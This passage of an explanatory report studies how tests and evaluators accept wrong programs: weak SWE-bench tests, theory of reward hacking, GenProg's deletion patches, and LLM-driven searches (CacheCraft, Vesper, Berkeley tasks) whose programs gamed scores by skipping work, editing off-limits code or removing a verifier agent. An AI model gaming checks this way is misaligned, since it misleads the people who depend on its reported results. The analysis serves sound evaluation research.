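| UTBoost's tests | 11,041 | fails an added test | 1.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | fails an added test | 19.8% |

The last two rows cover the same patches, so the difference between 1% and 20% comes entirely from how thoroughly the auditors checked them. One bug that only the stronger tests caught was in patches to Django, a system for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database, through a function that accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", but 25 of the passing patches fail when a user has entered the password as a number, because they don't convert it to text.

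Under the stronger tests, the top system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell from first place to fifth. These figures give a rough estimate of *f*. If the new tests are right, 37.8% of that system's patches were wrong, including 16.6% that had passed the original tests. The original tests therefore passed about 44% of its wrong patches, far more than the 2% in the earlier example.

That estimate depends on the new tests being right. For many real tasks, nobody has written down exactly what a correct program must do, so a patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix may still be correct. When the PatchDiff researchers inspected 77 of their 260 suspicious patches by hand, they judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Wu and colleagues also describe a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches from older repair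 systems, and all five agreed on only 118.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that 26.8% of passing patches failed new tests written to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix, though that figure is a difference between two pass rates and may be a share of all patches rather than of passing ones. The best evidence so far is that between a twelfth and a quarter of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified are wrong, though the higher figures are less certain. All of these wrong patches could have passed without any attempt to trick the tests.

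A pass may also be recorded by mistake. UTBoost found that SWE-bench's software sometimes misread test logs, and correcting this changed the results for 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified.

### Correct programs that fail

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. Because the sample included only tasks that o3 had trouble with, that percentage is a poor guide to the other 362. But the roughly 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16% of the whole benchmark was defective, even though it had already been screened for such faults.

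In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task, from the pylint project, is to add type information to diagrams of a program. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers wrote for their own fix and which the task description doesn't mention. A patch that solves the problem without defining a function by that name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

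Tests that reject correct programs also make a pass less reliable. If a fraction *p* of programs are correct, and correct and incorrect programs pass at rates *t* and *f*, theיprobability that a passing program is correct is *tp* / (*tp* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With *p* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.02, rejecting half of all correct programs lowers this probability from 72% to 57%. Stricter tests are an improvement only if they cut *f* by a larger factor than *t*. Stroebl and colleagues regard wrongful rejection as the lesser problem because a system can always generate more programs. This holds only if some correct program can pass, and each extra attempt may produce an incorrect program that passes.

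Passing an unfair test may also suggest that the model has seen the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named `edit_only`, which is not in the task description. The model's reasoning included the possibility that a later version of Django had added it. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark.

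The replacement benchmark had similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them, which then went through two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

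*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a separate repair effort that started with 119 tasks users had publicly reported as faulty. The effort revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests required details, such as exact wording or order, that the task did not specify.

Repairing weak tests can easily make them too strict. When Yu and colleagues inspected the tests they had added, they found that for 53 of the 500 tasks, code could pass only if it matched some peculiarity of the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before publishing their main results.

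### Tests written by language models

Tasks outside benchmarks seldom come with hidden tests, so coding systems often have a language model write the tests. The program and the tests may then share the same misunderstanding. For example, a model that overlooks the words "even length" in a request can write a program that ignores the condition and tests that never check it, so the program passes.

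Wu and colleagues measured, on 449 real tasks, how often patches that pass model-written tests are wrong. Among the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed such tests, 50 (22%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33%) failed. The researchers then let each model revise its patches in response to the test results. This raised the number passing the model-written tests by 22 for each model, but the number that also passed the hidden tests rose by only eight for Claude and nine for GPT-4o.

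Using such tests as a filter can also reject many correct patches. In an experiment on another benchmark, SWT-Bench, 48% of the patches that passed the filter were correct by the benchmark's own tests, but the filter had rejected four out of five correct patches.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) sets a harder standard. It starts with 1,144 tasks from three benchmarks and removes those that were too easy or whose official tests a language model judged weak or over-strict, which leaves 619. Each task has many correct and incorrect patches. The best system wrote tests that failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix for 59% of tasks. Its tests also accepted every correct patch in the sample and rejected every incorrect one for only 9% of tasks. This standard is severe because a single error over a large collection of patches counts as failure, and the official tests used to decide which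 patches were correct may still have faults. Still, most of the test suites that failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix misjudged at least one other patch, and a search that tries thousands of programs has many chances to find one that its tests misjudge.

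## What happens when a search optimises an incomplete objective?

A weak evaluator accepts some wrong programs because nobody wrote the test that would have caught them. A search can make this worse. If programs can score higher by neglecting part of the intended goal, the search keeps those programs and builds later ones from them.

### A small example

Suppose a developer divides 10 units of effort between a program's speed, *s*, and its accuracy, *a*. Effort on each has diminishing returns, and the program's true value is √*s* + √*a*. The evaluator measures only speed, so the score is √*s*. The search therefore moves effort from accuracy to speed as long as the score rises.

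| Speed *s* | Accuracy *a* | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Up to *s* = 5, the search does what the developer wants. The program starts out accurate but slow, so the first extra unit of speed adds 0.32 to its true value, while the lost unit of accuracy takes away only 0.18. Beyond *s* = 5, each extra unit of speed adds less value than the lost accuracy takes away. By *s* = 8, the true value has fallen back to where it started, although the score has risen at every step.

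A developer who checked the results at *s* = 5 would conclude that the score works well, and might let the search continue. If the program had already been well balanced, the search would have made it worse from the first step.

### When an incomplete score is sure to do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has *L* attributes that people care about, and true value rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all grow indefinitely. The designers give an optimiser a score, or "proxy", that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. The optimiser changes the world gradually and eventually raises the score as far as the limits allow.

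Every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible level if this process settles. If an ignored attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could raise the score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources on one that is scored, so the process would not have finished.

An attribute can reach its minimum without disastrous results. In the example, the program at *s* = 10 still has a true value of 3.16, because accuracy can't fall below zero. The main theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. For any level of true value, however bad, optimising the score eventually brings true value down to that level or below it if the minimum of an ignored attribute is low enough. This holds for every continuous score that rises with the attributes it includes, and for every method of optimisation, provided that, for any level of true value, the possible states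 that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

Diminishing returns are one way to meet this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute *x* as (∂*U*/∂*x*) / (∂*C*/∂*x*), where *U* is true value and *C* measures the use of resources. This is the rate at which true value rises as more resources go into that attribute. The condition holds if *U* and *C* are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources, and each sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows. In the speed example, each unit of speed takes one unit of effort, so its sensitivity is 1/(2√*s*), which shrinks towards zero as *s* grows. If true value were simply *s*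 + *a*, both sensitivities would stay at 1, and moving all the effort to speed would do no harm.

The paper illustrates the theorem with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, which compete for users' limited attention. When the system optimises only revenue and engagement, total value rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with every other pair of the four.

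Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to make the optimiser leave every ignored attribute unchanged, in which case a suitable score can rise only if true value rises too. But designers often can't list the attributes they have ignored. The second is to keep revising the score so that it covers the attributes with the highest current sensitivity. Each revision then brings an improvement, provided the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react.

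### Does the model fit program search?

Part of the theorem fits program search well. It doesn't depend on how the optimiser works, so it makes no difference whether new programs come from random changes or from a language model. Programs also have limited running time and memory, and dropping a check or rounding a number is a common way to save both.

However, the theorem describes where optimisation ends, not how soon the harm begins. Suppose the starting program had a speed of 2 and an accuracy of 5, and wasted the other 3 units of effort. A search could then raise its speed to 5 without reducing its accuracy. A better algorithm often makes a program faster in this way, and a search may use up its budget before it has removed all the waste.

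The model also assumes gradual change, which would give an attentive developer time to stop, but a single edit can remove a whole feature from a program. On the other hand, the theorem requires a score that keeps rising with the attributes it includes. A set of pass-or-fail tests doesn't work like that, because once every test passes, sacrificing more accuracy can't raise the score.

A more serious mismatch is that the score in the theorem's model correctly measures the attributes it includes, while an evaluator's score may not. If a program can tamper with the clock that times it, its measured speed can rise while its real speed stays the same. The theorem doesn't cover this case, which can occur without any trade-off between speed and accuracy.

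### Can an incomplete score be safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a score can mislead at all. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and its "policy" is its rule for choosing actions. They call a score and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

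where *J*₁ is a policy's expected score and *J*₂ its expected true reward. In other words, π′ scores higher but π is better. The programs with *s* = 5 and *s* = 10 are such a pair. Ties don't count, so a safe score may ignore a difference between two policies but must never reverse it.

The main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the score counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, it is still incomplete but not hackable. The kitchen is worth no more than either room that counts, so ignoring it can never make the score rank a worse choice above a better one.

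This safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, and another always cleans the kitchen. The first has an expected score of 0.5 and an expected true reward of 0.5, while the second has a score of 0 and a true reward of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is available, a score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the score or the true reward is the same for every policy.

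For a finite set of policies, however, "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that there is always an unhackable score that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This result covers program search, because there are only finitely many programs up to a given length and choosing one from a list is a very simple reinforcement learning problem. But it is of little practical help. One way to build a safe score is to take the true ranking and declare a tie between two neighbours, which requires already knowing the true ranking. With millions of possible programs, an ordinary score is hackable if it reverses the true order of even one pair.

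Skalse and colleagues suggest limiting the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation. FunSearch's fixed skeleton is an example of a limited set, since it builds a valid cap set from any priority function that runs.

A hackable score doesn't always lead to reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition also counts a score as hackable when it rates some excellent policy low, and that a search may never find such a policy. It is more worrying when a bad policy gets a high score and is easy to find. They cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues designed flawed scores for a range of simulated tasks and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some such experiments, the true reward rose with the score at first and then suddenly collapsed.

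*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a standard that is easier to apply. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation, and counts an optimised policy as reward hacking only if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. Suppose the base is the program with *s* = 2, which has a true value of 4.24. Stopping at *s* = 7 does not count as reward hacking, because the true value there is 4.38. Going on to *s* = 10 does, because the true value falls below 4.24. A developer could apply the same standard by comparing the program a search selects with the one it started from, on everything that matters, not just the score.

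### Six kinds of specification gap

The table shows six kinds of specification gap, which differ in how the evaluator falls short. The examples use a hypothetical search for a program that plans delivery van routes. The evaluator scores each program by the total distance driven in a simulated city, and shorter distances score better.

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing constraint | The evaluator doesn't check that the van visits every address, so a program can skip the remote ones. |
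| Unenforced rule about what may be edited | The search should change only the planning function, but a candidate can also overwrite the table of distances. |
| Approximate or corruptible measurement | The evaluator rounds each leg of the route to the nearest kilometre, so a program can add a stop every 400 metres and score a total distance of zero. |
| Too few test inputs | The evaluator uses orders from the same five days every time, so a program can store good routes for those days and plan badly on others. |
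| Unfaithful simulator | Simulated vans can make a U-turn on a motorway. |
| Unscored quality | The routes are short but so complicated that drivers keep getting lost. |

A missing constraint and an unscored quality fit the theory of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell most closely, because in both cases the score leaves out something that matters. With too few test inputs, the evaluator leaves out performance on all other inputs. In the remaining three cases, the score may not even measure distance correctly.

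Real cases often combine several kinds of evaluator fault. Other classifications sort cases by what the optimiser does. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), for example, separates interference with the reward mechanism from the use of bugs in the environment. Sorting by fault is more useful to a developer who has to repair the evaluator, because the fault indicates the repair, such as adding a check for a missing constraint or making an inaccurate simulator more realistic.

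### GenProg

These problems are older than language models. GenProg, a 2009 system for repairing faulty C programs, used the same basic loop as FunSearch. It randomly deleted, copied or moved existing code in a program, scored each version by the number of tests it passed, and built new versions from the best. *GenProg*, by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, explains that the tests represented both the bug and the behaviour that the repair had to preserve. In 2012 the developers tried the system on 105 defects in open-source programs with more than 10,000 tests in total, and reported repairs for 55.

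In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches. They applied each one, rebuilt the program, ran it on the original test inputs and compared its output with the correct output. They then analysed every patch that produced the correct output to see whether it fixed the defect. They did the same for two related systems, AE and RSRepair, which searches at random.

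| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Right output on every test input | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Of these, equivalent to a single deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Of these, correct | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 of 105 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 105 |

Of the GenProg patches, 304 gave a wrong output on at least one of the tests they had supposedly passed. Nearly all the test scripts for libtiff, an image library, checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops and that is normally 0 if there was no error. A patched program could therefore produce the wrong image and still pass. This flaw in the tests accounted for 137 of the 304 bad patches.

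The other 167 were for PHP, a programming language whose test script is itself written in PHP. GenProg ran the script with the patched version, so a faulty patch could disrupt the script that was supposed to detect the fault. GenProg also read only part of the exit status and took some crashes for success. Because of these two flaws, random edits were enough to corrupt the evaluator's measurement.

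Most of the 110 remaining patches were deletions. Qi and colleagues counted a patch as a deletion if it had the same effect as removing one statement or block of code, or as inserting a command to leave the function or program early. Typically, one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, and the patch stopped the failure by removing the feature.

In libtiff, a faulty safety check sometimes rejected valid input. GenProg removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary jobs, such as decompressing non-empty files.

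A deletion that made the failing test pass scored the same as a genuine repair, and deletions were much easier to find. To test this explanation, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg. Its patches were correct for three defects, compared with two for GenProg. Removing code was the right repair in a few cases, but on these defects GenProg's more elaborate search had no advantage over simply trying deletions.

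Qi and colleagues then fixed the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and repeated the GenProg runs that had produced them. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them incorrect. After two more tests ruled these out, GenProg found no patches.

One likely reason is that GenProg could not make most of the correct repairs. A later system, SPR, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only three of those were among the changes that GenProg could make. Another likely reason is that the score gave the search little guidance. Most defects had only one failing test, so a half-finished repair usually scored no better than the original program.

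### The developers' response

The GenProg team had described many of these problems before the re-examination. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of GenProg's creators, describes a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data such as a completed form. Given five tests, GenProg produced a repair that removed the server's support for POST requests altogether. After a sixth test was added, it produced a good repair.

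The best-known case comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contained no two numbers in the wrong order. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input, which would have ruled out the empty list.

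In another case, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg's repair passed by deleting the file and producing no output. Nothing stopped the program from changing the evaluator's files. Weimer advises anyone writing tests for such a system to ask whether a program that is empty, runs forever or always crashes could pass them.

According to Weimer, a repair is only as good as the technique or the tests, whichever is worse. This fits both the web server, where one more test was enough, and the later runs by Qi and colleagues, where better tests showed that the technique was the limit.

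After the re-examination, the team acknowledged on its web page for the benchmark, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, that some of the test suites, especially libtiff's, were inadequate for strong claims about correctness. The team also thanked Qi and colleagues there for studying the problem, and the page links to a clarification that the team published in 2017. In a letter to Communications of the ACM about a December 2019 article on program repair, Martin Rinard, who worked on the re-examination, complained that the GenProg team had known of the results since autumn 2014 and still had websites without the necessary corrections. He also pointed out that 36 of the 105 defects were deliberate changes by the programs' developers, not bugs.

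In their 2025 retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, GenProg's creators (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues) accept that tests are always partial, but argue that later researchers have set too strict a standard by comparing each patch with the developers' own fix. One of their examples is a GenProg patch for OpenLDAP, a directory server, that removed a faulty loop and so limited certain request codes to 127 values. The developers' fix had no such limit, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 codes, so the two fixes behave identically in practice.

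They also defend some deletions that do remove a feature. In an earlier experiment, a patch closed a security hole in PHP but disabled one kind of text replacement. The team replayed 12,000 past requests, and the share whose responses changed was not statistically different from zero. If an attack is under way and no programmer is available, losing a rarely used feature may be better than leaving the hole open.

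These are fair points about what counts as a good repair, but they don't make the original figures valid. Qi and colleagues supplied a test exposing the fault in each patch they judged incorrect, and most of the 414 patches had already given wrong output on the original test inputs.

Studies of other bugs have found similar results. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) describes a manual check of 84 patches that had passed their tests. Of these, 11 were correct, 61 were incorrect, and 12 were not clearly either. Some of the incorrect patches removed faulty behaviour that no test required, and others fitted the particular test data.

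*How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) summarises an experiment with GenProg and RSRepair on 998 bugs. The patches often broke functions that had few tests, and tests that covered more of the code led to better patches. According to *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020), most of the machine-made patches failed held-out tests, but novice programmers' patches in the same experiment were correct about as often.

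### Beyond program repair

Similar cases are common wherever a search optimises a score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary methods, includes the sorting program. It attributes such results partly to tests written with human programmers in mind. No human programmer would repair a sorting program by making it return an empty list, so the test's author had no reason to forbid it.

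Such failures also occur in hardware. Skalse and colleagues mention an evolved electronic circuit that was supposed to generate a regular signal. It had no working oscillator of its own and instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers, so it produced the signal only in that room.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the collection to modern machine learning with 26 accounts representing the work of more than 100 researchers. In one, a system faked success in a video game through a drug-induced hallucination within the game. The collection also includes successes, such as designs for quantum optics experiments that looked impossible. Researchers remember and submit the most striking cases, so collections like these show how varied such failures are but not how often they happen.

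### What changes with language models

GenProg edited code without using any information about its purpose. Its edits could succeed partly because around 30% of random changes to source code do no harm, according to Le Goues and colleagues. But this kind of search finds simple exploits far more easily than complex ones. A single deletion can stop a test from failing, while a real repair often needs several changes that work only together.

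A language model's edits draw on the surrounding code, the description of the task and a large body of human programming. It can therefore find correct repairs much more easily, including those that need code the program doesn't yet contain. Even under the stricter tests of Yu and colleagues, the best systems passed on more than 60% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, whereas GenProg produced correct patches for only two of the 105 defects in its own benchmark. A model that has learned the purpose of sorting is also less likely to propose code that just returns an empty list.

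The same knowledge lets a language model write more complex exploits. A program that recognises a test input and returns a stored answer, or replaces the function that measures its running time, needs several lines of code that work together. Random edits would almost never produce those lines, but a language model can write them in a single step, especially if its prompt includes the evaluator's source code or the error messages from earlier attempts.

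## How do evolved programs exploit a missing check?

The exploits that language models find are sometimes very simple. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. In CacheCraft, their project to evolve rules for what a language model should keep in its working memory, a model deleted five characters from a working program, and the program's score rose almost to the highest possible value.

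### CacheCraft and the missing slice

When a language model reads a prompt, it calculates two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, and stores them so it can refer back to the token while it writes its answer. This store, the KV cache, grows with the prompt. In an example from the paper, the cache takes up about 4 GB for an 8,192-token prompt, and discarding three quarters of the tokens reduces it to about 1 GB.

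A compression rule scores each token by its likely importance and keeps the highest-scoring ones, up to a fixed budget. At 88% compression, for example, the budget for a prompt of 4,096 tokens is 491 tokens. Each CacheCraft candidate has one function that scores the tokens and another, `select_tokens_to_keep`, that returns the positions of the tokens to keep.

The evaluator applied each candidate to the cache of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how well the model did on part of RULER, a benchmark of 13 tasks that involve finding and combining information in long prompts. Llama scored 95.7 on the full benchmark without compression. The researchers wanted a rule that kept accuracy high with a small cache, but the evaluator measured only accuracy and did not check whether each candidate kept to its budget.

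The original program selected the tokens with one expression:

`np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

Suppose five tokens, numbered 0 to 4, have scores 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4, and the budget *k* is 2. `np.argpartition` rearranges the token numbers so that the two with the highest scores come last, for example 3, 1, 4, 2, 0. The slice `[-k:]` then takes the last two, 2 and 0. Without the slice, the expression returns all five token numbers.

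In two of four 500-iteration runs, the language model removed the slice, so the returned list contained every token in the prompt. The surrounding code kept every token in that list, so Llama answered with its memory intact and both programs scored 95.6. CacheCraft tests candidates in stages, but each stage measured only accuracy, so a program that compressed nothing passed them all. The researchers became suspicious because the score was so close to the uncompressed score of 95.7, and they found the fault when they looked at which tokens the programs kept.

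They restored the slice and ran both programs again at 88% compression.

| Rule | RULER score |
|---|---|
| No compression | 95.7 |
| FRC, the rule that Poudel and colleagues recommend | 84.6 |
| Best published rule in the comparison | 70.6 |
| One affected program, repaired | 68.2 |
| Weakest published rule in the comparison | 42.2 |
| The other affected program, repaired | 27.0 |

The evaluator had given both programs the same score, although one was about as good as the published rules and the other was worse than all of them. When a program keeps every token, how its scoring function ranks them makes no difference. The evaluator could therefore no longer distinguish a decent scoring function from a poor one, which was the purpose of the search.

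A milder version of the fault would have been harder to notice. FRC scores 84.6 when it keeps 12% of the tokens and 94.0 when it keeps 25%, so a program that kept twice as many tokens as its budget allowed could gain around nine points without matching the uncompressed score.

Poudel and colleagues added the missing condition to the output contract. The evaluator now checks that the number of returned tokens equals the budget, that no token appears twice and that every number refers to a token in the prompt. It rejects any other output as invalid instead of giving it a low score. Rules that keep or discard whole chunks of text have a looser contract, because the chunks may not add up to exactly the budget. As the paper describes it, this contract sets no upper limit on the number of tokens, so staying within the budget still depends on the code that selects the chunks.

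### A boundary that the software did not enforce

For a longer run of 1,500 iterations, the researchers narrowed the editable region to the scoring formula. The function `select_tokens_to_keep` was outside that region, and a comment in the file marked it off limits.

At iteration 1073, the best program used the same three measures of attention as FRC, with different weights, although the search had started from a formula built on other measures. It scored 90.7 at 83% compression, very close to FRC's 91.2. At iteration 1264, a program that scored 95.6 replaced it. The new program's version of `select_tokens_to_keep` no longer had the slice. This program came from a different island and was not descended from the one it replaced.

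CacheCraft ran on OpenEvolve, where two comments in the file mark the start and end of the editable region. The language model proposes each change as a passage to find and its replacement. The version of OpenEvolve that CacheCraft used did not check whether the passage was between the markers, so it accepted changes outside the editable region too.

The paper's appendices are inconsistent about whether the prompt told the model to stay inside the region and whether the evaluator already checked the number of tokens during this run. Such an instruction might have made the edit less likely, but OpenEvolve would still have accepted it, whereas a working token check would have rejected the program.

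Early in the same run, on another island, the model also edited code outside the region it was allowed to change, cutting a data structure from 22 fields to five. According to Poudel and colleagues, that code stayed intact by chance in the ancestors of the program from iteration 1073.

The researchers reported the program from iteration 1073 as the run's result and discarded the later one. They estimate that about ten lines of code would make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the markers. Google Cloud describes the code around AlphaEvolve's editable region as "immutable boilerplate", which suggests its service does enforce the boundary.

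### How a false score spreads

A program with a false high score also influences the programs that come after it. In CacheCraft's set-up this could happen in several ways.

OpenEvolve sorts programs into cells by length and by how unusual their code is, and keeps only the best program in each cell. A new program replaces the stored one only if its score is strictly higher. Llama scores about 95.7 with its whole cache, so a rule that actually discards tokens has almost no chance of beating the false program's 95.6. The false program is therefore likely to stay in its cell until the run ends.

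The system picks parents by score (weighted 70%) and recency (30%). A new program with a falsely high score does well on both. Each prompt also includes three to five other programs, chosen because they scored well or are unusual, so code without the slice may appear in the prompt even when the language model is rewriting a different parent. At regular intervals, each island copies some of its best programs to the next island. When the run ends, the system returns the program with the highest score.

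The selection rule determines how much a false score distorts the choice of parents. Under FunSearch's rule at a temperature of 1, for example, a lead of 4.9 points would make the false program about 130 times as likely to be chosen as the valid one. If a system selects by rank, the size of the lead makes no difference, but ranking first can still make a program much more likely to be chosen.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tested Vesper, a system of the second kind, on the circle-packing problem. Vesper takes 70% of parents from the top fifth of an island's programs and the rest from the others. An island holds at most five programs, so the top fifth is a single program. A program that ranks first with a false score therefore supplies about 70% of the parents on its island.

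Vesper normally has a second language model inspect each candidate for exploits. When the researchers switched this check off and used GPT-5.2-Codex, some candidates scored more than 10 billion, even though the best genuine packings score about 2.636. Ishibashi and colleagues argue that one such program can make the rest of a search "effectively meaningless".

Their own results are less drastic, since the best valid packing scored 2.63599 with the inspection on or off. The researchers made only two runs with each set-up, and the search may have found the good packings before false scores dominated. But the result shows that a search contaminated by false scores can still yield a good program, provided someone can tell it apart from the false ones. This was easy in circle packing because the researchers could discard every score above 3.

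Contamination went further in one task that Oved and colleagues used to compare evolution with independent sampling. The task is to order 300 database transactions so that the database finishes them quickly. The evaluator accepted schedules that left transactions out, and a schedule with only three transactions finishes very quickly. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score.

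Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with an exploit as the top-scoring program. Those 3 runs distorted the comparison because researchers judge a method by the best program from all its runs. One of the three evolutionary systems appeared to do 5.06 times as well as independent sampling, but only 1.02 times as well after Oved and colleagues removed the exploits.

### Four missing conditions at Berkeley

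The transaction task comes from a larger collection at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and a third open system on ten problems in computer systems design. Many of the results were good, but on four problems the search also found programs that exploited the evaluator.

Some language models contain many "experts", sections of the network that each handle only some of the tokens. GPUs that hold popular experts can become overloaded, so in one problem a program has to decide how many copies of each expert to make and which GPU should hold each copy. The evaluator scored programs equally on speed and on how evenly they spread the work. One candidate spread the work very evenly by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, which left it little work to distribute.

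In another problem, called Prism, several language models share a group of GPUs, and a program has to place them so that no GPU receives too many requests relative to its free memory. One candidate deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Deleting it should have stopped the program with an error, but the candidate also contained code that caught the error and continued, so it could place models whether or not they fit.

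The Cloudcast problem is to copy data from one cloud data centre to several others as cheaply as possible. The data travels in parts called partitions. One candidate program was supposed to change only the routes, but it also left out some of the partitions, which cut the cost by 90%. A legitimate solution that sent data through cheap intermediate locations cost 31% less than sending a separate copy to each destination.

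The remaining case involved teams of language-model agents that write software together. Some candidates scored well by bypassing one stage of the evaluation, so they never did the full task.

A related exploit on the same problem shows how a score can encourage this. The evaluator calculated the score as 1/(1 + *F*), where *F* is the number of failures that a language model found in the agents' work, including mistakes in verification. When the researchers allowed the search to change which agents were in the team, it removed the agent that verified the others' work, which eliminated a source of penalties. The new team completed 30% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 40% for the original team and 53% for an earlier evolved team with better verification.

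The table lists what each of the four evaluators left out.

| Problem | Missing condition | Check that would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Distributing experts | Every expert stays available | Require at least one copy of each expert |
| Prism | The models on each GPU fit in its memory | Add up their sizes and compare the total with the evaluator's own copy of the limit |
| Cloudcast | Every destination receives all the data | Compare the partitions that arrive with those that the source should send |
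| Agent teams | The team completes every stage of the task | Confirm that each stage ran, and test the finished software |

Cheng and colleagues report adding the check for experts. The other three follow from their descriptions of what went wrong.

In Prism, the evaluator needs its own copy of the limit because a candidate can change any value it supplies. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes an evaluator that applies this principle to programs that train a language model. It sets the training data, the test data and the length of the test passages when the program starts, and it replaces the candidate's measure of prediction error with its own, so any changes the candidate made to these have no effect.

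In the Cloudcast task, Oved and colleagues found plans that delivered every partition but had a false price. The simulator had calculated the price from network data that the candidate program submitted, instead of the network that the task supplied. Checking that all the partitions arrive doesn't catch this fault, and neither does rerunning the program, which gives the same false price. The researchers caught it only by comparing the two networks.

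The audit by Oved and colleagues also supports the view that missing checks were the cause. In 22 of 120 runs on their version of Prism, the best program failed a check on how many requests it served. The evaluator would accept a program that answered only 2% of them. On circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, where the evaluators check the output themselves, they found no exploits among the best programs from 240 runs. The comparison isn't controlled, because the tasks are of different kinds, but all of them used the same language model and search systems.

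Cheng and colleagues blame the exploits in Prism and Cloudcast partly on a setting that let the language model rewrite the whole file. They recommend small edits instead, which they expect to keep code outside the editable region safe. But CacheCraft's search used small edits in OpenEvolve and still changed code outside that region. Small edits therefore protect the evaluator only if the software also rejects changes outside the region.

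### Is it cheating?

The word "cheating" suggests that someone knew a rule and chose to break it. A courier who scans undelivered parcels knows what the company wants, but it is much less clear that the language model in CacheCraft knew what was wanted.

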